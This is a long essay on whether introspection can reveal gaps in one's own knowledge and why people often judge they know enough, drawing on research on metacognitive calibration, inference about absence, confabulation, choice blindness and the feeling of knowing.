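# Whether introspection can reveal the limits of one's own thinking, and why it often reports that one knows enough

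## What it means to report the limits of one's own thinking

People often wrongly judge that they know enough, or have thought well enough, to go ahead with something. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) gives the example of a driver who pulls up behind another car at a stop sign. When the traffic clears and the car in front doesn't move, the driver behind gets annoyed and honks. Then a mother pushing a stroller comes into view. Both drivers agree that nobody should drive into a pedestrian, but the one behind didn't know she was there and assumed that no relevant information was missing.

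Suppose a passenger had asked that driver, "Do you know enough to honk?" The driver might have examined their own thinking honestly and noticed that they knew too little, or they might have noticed nothing and sincerely answered "yes". The same could happen to a student who decides to stop revising or a doctor who settles on a diagnosis. These cases raise two questions that belong partly to epistemology and partly to psychology. Can introspection reveal that one's information or reasoning falls short? And why do people who introspect so often conclude that they know enough?

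### Introspection and metacognition

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind that others cannot use to learn about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that few philosophers dispute: the process must aim at knowledge of mental states rather than outside things, concern only one's own mind, and concern what is happening in that mind now or was happening a moment ago. Someone who discovers she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has learned about her own mind, but not by introspection. An introspective report is a statement made from this first-person position, such as "I'm not sure" or "I've lost the thread".

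These conditions limit what "I know enough" can mean. When a student says it the night before an exam, the statement is partly about the student's present state of mind. It is also about what will be on the exam and how much the student will have forgotten by morning, and nobody can introspect either of those. In the encyclopedia's similar example, no one can know by introspection alone that they will feel depressed if their candidate loses in November. To say that one knows enough is to compare something in the mind with a demand outside it, and introspection can supply at most one side of that comparison.

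Metacognition is a broader term than introspection. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, uses it for the mechanisms that let people form beliefs about their other mental operations. People can then use these beliefs to guide their own behaviour or share them with others. Much of this happens without words. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, treats introspection as the explicit part of metacognitive monitoring, whose results a person can express.

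Most psychologists start from the framework that Nelson and Narens set out in *Metamemory* (1990), which divides thinking into two levels. The object-level is the ordinary work of learning a word or searching for a name. The meta-level contains a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up from the object-level, which updates the model. Control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops the work. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

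The student begins with what Nelson and Narens call a norm of study, which is the mastery she thinks the test will need plus a margin for forgetting. After each attempt at an item, she judges how well she knows it, and she stops when that judgement reaches the norm. "Enough" therefore means that she judges her knowledge to have met her own standard, and she can go wrong by setting the standard too low or by overestimating what she knows. *The More Insufficient, the More Avoidance?*, a paper on how people look for information during acute risks, similarly defines felt insufficiency as the gap between a person's own threshold and what the person knows.

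Control depends on the model, and the model can be wrong. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which Nelson and a colleague told college students to keep studying each item until they were sure of getting 100% right on a coming recall test. The students then recalled 49%. They had followed the instruction as far as they could tell, and the control loop had worked, but it relied on a wrong judgment of what they had learned. The experiment allowed only one period of study per item, and Nelson and Narens note that people routinely learn things to mastery, so the figure should not stand for all learning. They also suggest that such errors can arise when people mistake the presence of a just-studied item in short-term memory for lasting knowledge.

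Nelson and Narens treat introspection as a specialist in optics treats a telescope. An early astronomer took the view through it as true, while the specialist studies where it is accurate and where it distorts. Sackur recommends the same attitude. When a person's own account conflicts with the best outside evidence about the mind, researchers side with the outside evidence, but they can still learn about introspection from the conflict. Part of this caution goes back to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate accounts of why they judge and act as they do. This approach works well for reports that one knows enough, because researchers can usually check them against how the person then performs.

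### Saying "enough" and merely not doubting it

Gehlbach and colleagues describe the assumption that one has enough information as tacit. The honking driver never said "I have all the information I need", and probably never thought it. When someone explicitly says "I know enough", they are answering a question that they or somebody else raised. People who act without doubt may not have examined their own thinking at all.

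The difference affects what we can blame for misplaced confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that introspection takes some effort of reflection and is not a constant background process. By that standard, the driver never introspected, so introspection did not fail. If most misplaced confidence is of this kind, asking people whether they know enough might correct much of it. If they still answer "enough" when asked, the problem is in what introspection can find. Both the statement and the unhesitating action count here as reports of sufficiency, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

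People can also report through their behaviour that they don't know enough. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on metacognition cites a study in which 20-month-olds, who do not yet talk about their mental states, turned to a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was. The entry distinguishes monitoring by feeling, such as the sense that a name is on the tip of one's tongue, from monitoring by concept, which rests on beliefs about one's own abilities. Someone who says "I'm good at this sort of thing, so I'll manage" is relying on such a belief and may not have examined the present attempt at all.

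### Missing information and failing faculties

The driver lacked information because the stroller was out of view, though the driver's eyes and reasoning may have been fine. Someone else might have every relevant fact and still fail because of a logical error, or because their memory or sight is no longer good enough. Fleming gives examples of both kinds of limit. A student who knows less than she thinks stops studying and goes out with friends, and a person who does not realise that his vision or hearing is failing does nothing to correct for it.

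Missing information and failing faculties pose different problems for introspection. Missing information lies outside the mind, so a person might examine their own thinking accurately and find no fault in it. A failing faculty is a fact about the person, so monitoring might detect it. But the person may need that same faculty to do the checking, as when someone relies on a poor memory to recall how often it has failed. Real cases mix the two. For example, a student may lack a fact in an exam because their memory failed.

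Gaps in knowledge also differ in whether the person is aware of them. A known unknown is information that one knows one lacks, like a new colleague's phone number, and an unknown unknown is information that one lacks without being aware of it. The US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the phrases famous, but Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, traces a fuller scheme to a 1993 paper by the philosopher Ann Kerwin, and then divides unknown unknowns further. Some are false convictions, as when a person believes that a tomato is a vegetable and learns from a botanist that it is a fruit. Others are matters the person has never thought of at all. The honking driver may have glanced at the crossing and wrongly concluded that it was empty, which is a false conviction that the driver could at least re-examine. If pedestrians never occurred to the driver, there was no such belief to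 re-examine.

### How researchers score the reports

To test such reports, researchers usually ask people many questions and have them state how likely each answer is to be right. They then compare the stated chances with the results. A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right, about 90% of those given with 90% confidence, and so on. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, an early report on the subject, says that when people state 90% confidence on moderately difficult questions, they are typically right about 75% of the time. Psychologists still argue over how much of this overconfidence is real.

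Calibration is only half of reporting the limits of one's own thinking. Suppose Ruth and Paul each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Ruth says she is 70% confident in every answer. Paul says he is 95% confident on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right. On the other 40, he says he is 75% confident and gets 16 right.

| | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Average confidence | 70% | 87% |
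| Overconfidence | 0 points | 17 points |
| Right when more confident | no difference in confidence | 90% |
| Right when less confident | no difference in confidence | 40% |

Ruth is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is useless for deciding which of her answers to check. Paul is overconfident by 17 points, yet his ratings separate answers that are 90% right from answers that are 40% right. This ability to tell one's own good answers from bad ones is called discrimination.

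A common way to combine the two is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out how it splits into parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O depends only on the share of right answers, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both people. C, the calibration error, is the squared gap between stated confidence and actual success at each level of confidence, averaged over the questions. R, called resolution, measures discrimination by the squared gap between success at each level and success overall. Ruth has C = 0 and R = 0, so she scores 0.21. Paul has a C of about 0.05 and an R of 0.06, so he scores about 0.20, very slightly better than Ruth despite his overconfidence.

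Paul's fault is also easier to repair. If he learned to say "90%" where he now says "95%", and "40%" where he now says "75%", his calibration would be perfect and his score would fall to 0.15. Relabelling can't help Ruth, because she gives every answer the same label. She might have arrived at 70% by remembering her usual quiz score, without examining her thinking about any of the questions. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of introspection, and discrimination within a run of answers is better evidence. But discrimination does not guarantee sound decisions about when one knows enough. If Paul goes ahead whenever he thinks he is more likely to be right than wrong, he will go ahead on all 100 questions, including the 40 on which he is usually wrong.

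For a long time researchers measured discrimination by the correlation between confidence and accuracy. Fleming and Lau describe two problems with this measure. The first is that it depends on temperament. A shy person who gives nearly every answer a low rating will show a weak correlation even if they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones quite well. The second is that it depends on the difficulty of the task. Someone who is purely guessing between two options will be right half the time, and no insight could pick out the lucky guesses. For this reason alone, monitoring looks better on easy tasks than on hard ones, and researchers comparing experts with novices could mistake a difference in skill for a difference in self-knowledge.

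Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell a signal from noise, called d′ ("d-prime"), from how ready the observer is to say "yes". Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau extended the theory to confidence in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (2012), with a measure called meta-d′. Roughly, meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with ideal self-monitoring would need to produce the real person's confidence ratings. If it equals the real person's d′, their confidence reflects all the evidence that went into their answers. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7, their confidence reflects only about 70% of that evidence. On a visual task, Maniscalco and Lau found that people were close to the ideal but measurably below it.

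Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on large existing datasets and found faults in all of them. Meta-d′ rose steeply as tasks became easier. Dividing it by d′ removed most of that dependence, but the resulting ratio varied a good deal from day to day in the same person, even when Rahnev computed it from 400 trials at a time, so it is safer for comparing conditions than for ranking individuals.

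All these methods need many answers from each person, which people seldom give in everyday life. Fleming and Lau point out that a single overall rating, such as a mark out of ten for one's own memory, cannot show whether a person who rates too high is reluctant to admit a weakness or unaware of it. The answer to "do I know enough?" is nearly always a single rating of this sort.

There are three competing views on why people so often think they know enough when they don't. The first is that a gap in knowledge leaves nothing in the mind for introspection to notice, so missing a fact feels the same as having all of them. The second is that people base their confidence on cues, such as how quickly or easily an answer came, and these cues can mislead them. The third is that the mind does monitor its own failures, and that feelings of error or of not knowing are useful but imperfect signs of them.

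## The view that missing information leaves nothing to notice

A driver who hasn't seen a pedestrian isn't aware of having missed her, because the crossing looks just as it would if it were empty. The psychologist Julian Jaynes, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the novelist R. Scott Bakker have each proposed a version of the view that missing information generally goes unnoticed in this way. They support it partly with argument and partly with imagery, and a good image can make an unproven claim feel proven.

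### The torch and the blind spot

Jaynes wrote that we cannot be conscious of what we are not conscious of. He compared this to asking a torch in a dark room to look for something with no light on it. Wherever the torch turns there is light, so it would have to conclude that there is light everywhere. Jaynes was arguing against the belief that consciousness runs through all of waking mental life. The Julian Jaynes Society's *Consciousness Behind Closed Doors* compares the torch to a refrigerator light, which is on every time someone opens the door to check. Susan Blackmore points to a similar, older image from William James, who likened some attempts at introspection to trying to turn up a gaslight quickly enough to see how the darkness looks.

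These are images, but the torch image contains the start of an argument. Everything the torch observes is true, but it wrongly generalises from the places it has lit to the places it hasn't, even though its own beam made the difference between them. Anyone who knew how torches work would avoid this mistake, so the image shows only that a torch unaware of its own beam would go wrong. The image is also about consciousness, and it would take a separate argument to show that it applies to an ordinary missing fact, such as where a pedestrian is.

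Dennett came closer to giving one when he discussed the blind spot, the small patch at the back of each eye where the optic nerve leaves and no light registers. Nobody sees a hole there, and many people suppose that the brain fills it in. *"Filling in" for Presentation* (2004), a blog post on Dennett's book *Consciousness Explained*, explains his reply that once the brain has made a judgement, it doesn't need to present the result again to an audience inside the head. His example is a wall covered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. A visitor sees at once that the portraits are all the same, without looking at each one. Dennett argues that the visitor's brain simply judges that the pattern continues. Real Sciences' *Dismantling the witness protection program*, a commentary on the same book, adds that the brain would need to fill in the hole only if it had some central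 mechanism that would notice the gap.

Dennett distinguishes failing to represent something from representing it as absent. In *Living on the Edge* (1993), he made the related remark that nobody can perceive an edge without representing both sides of it. The argument is that lacking information doesn't by itself lead people to notice the gap, because they would have to represent something as missing, and the lack alone doesn't produce that representation.

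The argument is hard to fault, but the words "by itself" limit what it proves. A clerk who expects post every day will notice when none comes, even though nothing arrives to announce its absence. Someone with the right expectation can detect even the blind spot. If you close your left eye, fix the right one on the left margin of a page and slide a fingertip to the right along a line of print, the fingertip vanishes and then comes back, though you know it must have been there all along.

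Dennett's argument also doesn't explain why people think they know enough. It explains why they might not notice that information is missing, but a person might fail to notice this without feeling that they know enough.

### From no felt gap to a feeling of having enough

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman used the phrase "what you see is all there is" to describe how people thinking intuitively build the most coherent story they can from the information they have, without allowing for what is missing. He asks whether a woman called Mindik, who is intelligent and strong, will be a good leader. The reader thinks "yes" before wondering whether the next two adjectives might be "corrupt" and "cruel".

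Kahneman's phrase summarizes an empirical claim, so experiments could refute it, though they could hardly refute Dennett's distinction. The claim also explains the positive feeling of knowing enough. On Kahneman's account, confidence depends on how coherent a person's story is, and a few facts can be easier to fit into a coherent story than many. But this explanation supports the rival view that people infer their confidence from cues at least as much, since coherence would be one of those cues.

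Bakker (2012) gives the most ambitious version of this view in *The Last Magic Show*. He puts the brain's processing at some 38,000 trillion operations per second, notes that only a small amount of information reaches awareness, and tries to explain several puzzling features of consciousness as results of this loss. According to the blog Conscious Entities, he holds that the limits of awareness are like the edge of the visual field, a border with only one side, so the information within them always appears complete, however poor it is. In a later essay, *From Scripture to Fantasy* (2017), Bakker applied the idea to philosophical reflection, which he thinks lacks "any means of intuiting the sufficiency" of the information it works on. He expects such reflection to miss information and to give no sign that any is missing.

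The border with one side illustrates Bakker's argument that a sense of insufficiency is itself information, and that a thinker who lacks it will carry on with what there is. This explains behaviour well. If nothing signals a shortage, nothing makes the driver hesitate before honking. The argument works less well for what the driver says when a passenger asks, "Do you know enough?" A person with no information either way could answer "I can't tell", and Bakker's argument doesn't explain why so many people answer "yes".

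Bakker's main example in the 2017 essay has the same limit. It comes from Kahneman, who reported that patients' ratings of the total pain of a past procedure reflect its worst moment and its end, but not its length. Bakker concludes that because memory doesn't keep track of the length, the length can't influence later decisions. This is a good example of information dropping out of a judgement without comment, but the ratings measure pain and don't show whether the patients would have described their memory of the procedure as complete.

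Conscious Entities raises two difficulties for Bakker. The first is that having little information is not the same as having too little, since a general may command perfectly well without knowing each cavalryman's boot size. The second concerns intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. Bakker thinks people are badly misinformed about it, and his theory seems to predict that they should find it unproblematic, yet they find it mysterious once they examine it. This may therefore be a case where people reached a limit in reflecting on their own thinking and noticed it.

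### What it takes to judge that nothing is missing

The missing step may lie in how people conclude that something is absent. The psychologist Matan Mazor, in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, describes a shopper looking for a durian, a tropical fruit with a powerful smell. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none, but then worries that something may be wrong with their nose. They sniff a mandarin, smell it, and become more certain that there are no durians, even though the mandarin showed only that they could smell.

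So the conclusion "there are no durians here" rests on two premises, that the shopper smells no durian and that the shopper would smell one if it were there. The second premise is a belief about the shopper. Mazor argues that judgements of absence in general depend on such beliefs, which come from a self-model, a simplified picture of what one's own senses, attention and memory would do in various circumstances. People seldom notice that they are relying on it. Someone who knows that there is no glass of water on the desk will probably say that they can see there isn't one, but they are relying on not seeing a glass and on believing that they would see one if it were there.

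Logicians call the general pattern the closed-world assumption. A reasoner who fails to find a proof of a statement treats it as false, on the grounds that a proof would have turned up if there were one. The assumption is safe in some cases and not in others. Mazor, Moran and Press, in *Beliefs About Perception Shape Perceptual Inference*, give the example of finding no mention of retirement on Taylor Swift's Wikipedia page and concluding that she hasn't retired. The cellist Natalia Gutman's page doesn't mention retirement either, but that is much weaker evidence that she hasn't retired, because editors update her page irregularly.

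People can conclude that they know enough by the same reasoning. Nothing seems to be missing, and they assume they would have noticed if something were. Dennett's argument explains why nothing seems to be missing so often, even to people who are missing something. To conclude from this that they know enough, they also need the assumption that they would have noticed a gap, and that assumption about themselves may be false.

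Experiments on memory suggest that people reason in this way. In one that Mazor describes, people who had memorised a list of names were more confident about whether their own name had been on it than about other names, both when it had been on the list and when it hadn't. A good memory for one's own name explains only their confidence when it had been there. To be confident that it hadn't, they also had to rely on the belief that they would have remembered it. Strack, Förster and Werth changed this kind of belief directly, by leading one group to think that common words are easier to remember than rare ones and another group to think the opposite. In a later memory test, people who thought common words were easier to remember were more likely to say that a common word was new to them.

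Some philosophers doubt that any inference is involved. Anna Farennikova describes a person who returns to a café table and sees at once, without reasoning, that their laptop is gone. She explains the experience as a mismatch between what the person expects and what they see. Mazor replies that if a waiter were standing in front of the table, there would still be a mismatch, but the owner wouldn't conclude that the laptop was gone, because they would know it could be hidden. People might instead learn by trial and error how long to search before giving up, and they do search for longer after missing something. But Mazor and Fleming found that people gave up faster on easy searches than on hard ones in the very first trial, before they had any experience of the task.

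The self-model is especially hard to introspect on because people can't always report what is in it. When researchers ask which words are easier to remember, people tend to choose common words, although rare words are easier to recognise. Yet in recognition tests, people are also better at rejecting rare words that weren't on the list, as if they knew they would have remembered them. Someone who asks "would I have noticed?" may therefore get an answer that differs from the assumption they are acting on.

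### How much a lack of doubt is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on what one believes about oneself. Suppose Nora makes 200 decisions and lacks something important in half of them. She has a doubt in 20% of the decisions where she lacks something important and in 5% of the others.

| | Doubt | No doubt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Nothing missing | 5 | 95 | 100 |
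| All decisions | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Before Nora examines her thinking about a decision, the chance that she is missing something is 50%. If she looks honestly and finds no doubt, the decision is one of the 175 in the "no doubt" column, and 80 of those have a gap. The chance is now 80/175, or about 46%, so she has learned almost nothing from looking.

But suppose she believes that she notices 95% of gaps. She would then expect to feel no doubt about 5 of the 100 decisions with a gap and 95 of the 100 without one. She concludes that when she feels no doubt, the chance of a gap is 5/100, or 5%. The difference between 46% and 5% comes entirely from her belief about how many gaps she notices. If she really did notice 95% of them, 5% would be correct, so it can be reasonable to take comfort from a lack of doubt.

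Experience could make Nora's misjudgment worse. Over the 200 decisions she has only 25 doubts, whereas someone who noticed 95% of gaps and had gaps in half of their decisions would have had about 100. She might conclude that she is poor at noticing gaps, but if nobody has told her how common they are, she can keep her high opinion of her ability and conclude that gaps are rare, occurring in about 8% of her decisions. She would then put the chance of a gap at about 0.5% whenever she found no doubt. To correct her, somebody would have to show her how the decisions turned out.

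### Whether people overrate what they would notice

Nora's 95% is made up, but there is evidence that people expect to notice much more than they do. Viewers often miss large changes between one view of a scene and the next, which psychologists call change blindness. Daniel Levin and colleagues (2000) described four such changes to students in a psychology class and asked whether they would notice them. Most said they would notice even fairly small changes that real observers had rarely detected. The researchers called this error "change blindness blindness". In a second experiment, people also overestimated how often others would notice the changes. Vanity is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and a mistaken belief about how vision works fits better.

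When the students made their predictions, they knew what was going to change, which real observers didn't. This may have made the changes seem more obvious than they are. The same could happen outside the laboratory, where a person who imagines missing a fact has to think of a particular one and can then hardly imagine overlooking it. But these experiments tested vision, so they don't establish how far people overrate their ability to notice a missing premise or an argument they haven't heard.

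The self-model can also err in the other direction. People find a backwards N among ordinary Ns almost at once, but when there isn't one, they search the letters one by one before saying so. Mazor suggests that their self-model doesn't represent how quickly a backwards N would catch the eye, so they underrate what they would notice and keep looking for something they would already have seen. Mazor's account of absence doesn't imply that people must be too ready to conclude that nothing is missing. That happens only if their self-model overrates what they would notice.

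People also seem to allow for the weakness of this kind of evidence. Mazor and colleagues ran three online experiments, each with about 250 people, who looked for a letter in flickering visual noise while black dots or stripes covered part of the display. The letter was present half the time. People took longer to judge correctly that it was absent than that it was present, typically 1.79 seconds against 1.33 in the first experiment, with similar differences in the other two. The one experiment that measured confidence found it slightly lower for absence, at 0.84 against 0.86 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. Earlier studies that Mazor reviews also found lower confidence in judgements of absence, even correct ones.

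This counts against any version of the view that says people treat not seeing a gap as equivalent to seeing that there is none. But a difference of 0.02 is only a small allowance for that distinction. These people also knew which letter to look for and had good reason to expect it. The honking driver had no such warning, and neither does a student who wonders whether there is anything else to revise.

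People differ in how much they allow for the chance that they missed something. When Mazor and colleagues covered more of a display, a letter became harder to see, so not seeing it was weaker evidence that it was absent. The extra covering consistently slowed some people's judgements of absence and consistently sped up other people's. The researchers attribute this difference to how much each person took the covering into account. The difference in confidence between judgements of presence and absence also depends on how experimenters hide the target. It shrinks or even reverses when they draw attention away from the target instead of making it faint. One explanation is that people can tell when their attention has lapsed but can't tell when a signal was too weak to reach them. If so, a distracted driver may realise through introspection that they shouldn't trust an empty-looking crossing,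 but an attentive driver whose view is blocked will not.

### Why people can still say "I don't know"

The obvious objection to this view is that people often notice gaps in their knowledge. Someone who doesn't have a new colleague's phone number will say so when asked for it. If missing information left nothing to notice, they couldn't give that answer.

The best reply is that the question makes the gap noticeable, because it specifies what is missing and the person tries to supply it and fails. Mazor illustrates this with the alphabet. If J is missing between I and K, readers see the gap immediately because they know exactly what should be there. When the expectation is vaguer, the same absence is harder to detect and readers are less sure of it. "Is anyone crossing in front of that car?" might have made the driver realise that they couldn't see. But "Do you know enough to honk?" doesn't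 mention a pedestrian, or anything else the driver could look for and fail to find.

This reply makes the view more plausible but weakens it to the claim that people overlook missing information unless a question, a routine or their own knowledge leads them to expect it. A doctor who knows that a diagnosis requires a certain blood test can notice that the result isn't in the file, while a patient reading the same file notices nothing, even if both examine their thinking equally carefully. On this version, introspection can reveal a shortage of information only to someone who already knows roughly what information the task needs.

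The reply could also become circular, because a defender of the view can always say that anyone who notices a gap must have expected something there. To avoid this, the defender has to say in advance which gaps people will miss, as Gehlbach and colleagues could when they gave some readers only half of the arguments about a school merger. Very fast "don't know" answers are harder to explain, because they seem to come before a search of memory could have failed. A defender might say that these answers also rest on the self-model, through the thought "I would have recognised that name". But then the mind is producing a quick and often useful sign of its own ignorance, which is close to the rival view of self-monitoring.

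A person can be very accurate when they report not knowing something and still often be wrong when they report knowing enough. In the invented example, Nora doubted that she knew enough in 25 cases, and something was missing in 20 of them (80%). She had no doubt in 175 cases, but something was missing in 80 of those (46%). She therefore noticed only 20 of the 100 cases in which something was missing.

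## The view that confidence is inferred from cues

People who say "I know enough" often feel sure, which is more than a lack of doubt. Many psychologists think that people can't observe directly how much they know, and that they infer it, without noticing, from cues such as how easily an answer comes. The cues are often good, so the conclusion is often right. It goes wrong when an answer comes easily for some reason other than being correct.

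### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, began with several psychologists' claim that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the process. When asked for their mother's maiden name, people know the answer at once but can't say how they found it. Yet they answer fluently when asked why they took a job or why they like a friend. If they can't observe the process, their answers must have another source.

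Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with those around them. A guest who says they enjoyed a party because "I liked the people there" has given a plausible reason. The guest may have checked only that their worst enemies were absent. Many such explanations are correct, but only because the shared theories happen to fit the case.

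In the best-known of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

It is less clear what the passers-by got wrong. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) imagines three people who each say they chose a pair of stockings because it was the brightest. Sylvia did think the pair on the right was the brightest, and chose it for that reason. Roberto chose it because of its position and sincerely came up with the explanation about brightness afterwards. Swati thought she was being asked for a good reason, not a cause, and gave one. Only Roberto's case fits Nisbett and Wilson's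 account. Bortolotti thinks his case is the most plausible, but grants that the others may sometimes occur.

Roberto is confabulating, which means giving an explanation without evidence for it and without intending to deceive. He could have said "I don't know", but he had no sense that he didn't know. This may be part of why the honking driver would answer "yes" and not "I can't tell", since a plausible answer was available and nothing indicated that it was a guess.

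*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study tested the wrong thing. The article argues that introspection should reveal the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of that process. A shopper could be fully aware of comparing the stockings without knowing why she chose the right-hand pair. This argument may defend introspection as philosophers define it, but it does little to help someone decide whether to trust a judgement, because the unnoticed cause still affected the judgement.

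Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Their better argument comes from comparing people's reports about themselves with the guesses of outsiders. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. People who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect such ratings. The researchers worked out the real effects by comparing the ratings of women who had read different versions.

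| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of the women's reports with the real effects | Correlation of the women's reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, where everyone agrees on what should count, but not what had affected the other three ratings. The outsiders were about as accurate on each rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were consulting the same theories. They proposed a strict test for anyone who disagrees, under which a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

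However, these correlations compare averages. Nisbett and Bellows couldn't measure how much the spilled coffee mattered to any one woman, so they couldn't have detected whether a woman knew that it had mattered unusually to her. Critics also objected to the statistical tests and found signs of self-knowledge when they reanalysed the data.

All of this concerns why people chose something, and "I know enough" is a different kind of report. Nisbett and Wilson connected the two when they asked why guesses about one's own mind feel like observations. They suggested that people are most certain of an explanation when only a few causes come to mind and these are vivid and plausible, whether or not any of them is the real one. They had no data on this and offered it as a prediction to test. They also pointed out that people rarely learn that such explanations are wrong. For example, an insomniac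 who blames stress can always find some in his life. If he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can conclude that the stress exhausted him.

### Choice blindness and interpreting oneself

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, went further and had people explain choices they hadn't made. Participants saw photographs of two women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment had ended. Some participants explained their choice by features that only the face they had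 rejected had. According to the British Psychological Society, the reasons people gave for swapped choices and for real ones didn't differ in emotion, detail or confidence.

In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They noticed no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit, or mango-scented tea for one that smelled of Pernod, an aniseed drink. People may miss swaps between faces because the faces look alike or because they only slightly prefer one, but those explanations work less well for taste and smell.

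People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people rejected the face they had wanted, with very high confidence, when they had reached it through the wrong movement. They seem to have treated their hand movement as evidence of what they had chosen. But the mind may still keep a record of the original choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they covertly detect swaps. If so, they retain some trace of the mismatch but don't report it.

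In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers developed a general theory from findings like these. People work out what others think by interpreting the behaviour they see and hear. Carruthers argues that people learn about their own judgements and decisions through the same faculty, and that it has direct access only to sensory material, including mental images and inner speech as well as sights and sounds. So a person can know fairly directly that a tune is running through their head, but they have to infer whether a sentence in their inner speech expresses a settled judgement.

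When the student preparing for an exam thinks "I've got this", on Carruthers's theory she has to interpret the sentence much as she would if a friend had said it to her. It might express knowledge or boredom with revising, and she interprets it using everything else she is aware of. She has far more evidence than her friend would, since nobody else can hear her inner speech, and Carruthers uses this to explain why people are usually right about themselves.

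He also explains why it doesn't feel like interpretation. The faculty relies on a simplified picture of the mind, in which people are in a mental state exactly when they think they are. This saves effort, but it rules out having a doubt that one hasn't recognised. Mazor describes a similar assumption, that one would have noticed if something were missing.

Many philosophers prefer a mixed theory, in which people usually introspect and fall back on interpretation only when introspection gives them nothing. Confabulation alone can't refute this theory, because it might occur only when people fall back on interpretation. Carruthers replies that people go wrong about themselves in just those cases where the behaviour and circumstances would also mislead an outsider. The mixed theory is consistent with that pattern but doesn't predict it. The dispute depends on whether people ever do better than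 a well-informed outsider could, which is Nisbett and Wilson's test.

### Whatever comes to mind

Memory researchers reached a similar view by studying how people who can't recall a name can often tell that they would recognise it. One explanation is that the mind has something like a computer's list of files, which shows that a file exists without opening it. The psychologist Asher Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argued that people can judge this without such a list.

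In Asher Koriat's accessibility model, a question sets off a search of memory that turns up fragments even when it doesn't find the answer, such as a first letter, a name that sounds similar, or the place where one heard the answer. The person can tell how much has come to mind and how easily, but can't directly tell which fragments are right. The feeling of knowing rises with both the amount and the ease. It predicts later success only because most of what comes to mind about something one has learned is correct.

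To test this, Koriat showed 30 students strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. The students named colours for the next 18 seconds, to stop them rehearsing, and then reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing for a string if they got any letter wrong, so they had reason to leave out letters they doubted. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of recognising the string among eight, and tried to pick it out.

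| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

The students' feelings of knowing were a good guide overall because 89% of the letters they reported were right. But Koriat also compared strings for which students had reported the same number of correct letters and different numbers of wrong ones. More wrong letters went with a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, but with worse recognition in 15 of 19. In two trials, a student reported four wrong letters, with an average rating of 90. In both trials, the student had perfectly recalled the previous string.

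Nonsense strings suit the model because people can consider only how many letters have come to mind. Koriat accepts that with real-world knowledge, people can sometimes weigh the content of what they remember. But his follow-up study, *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, found a similar pattern with general-knowledge questions. The more readily a question brought answers to mind, the more strongly people felt that they knew the answer, regardless of whether they could recognise the right one.

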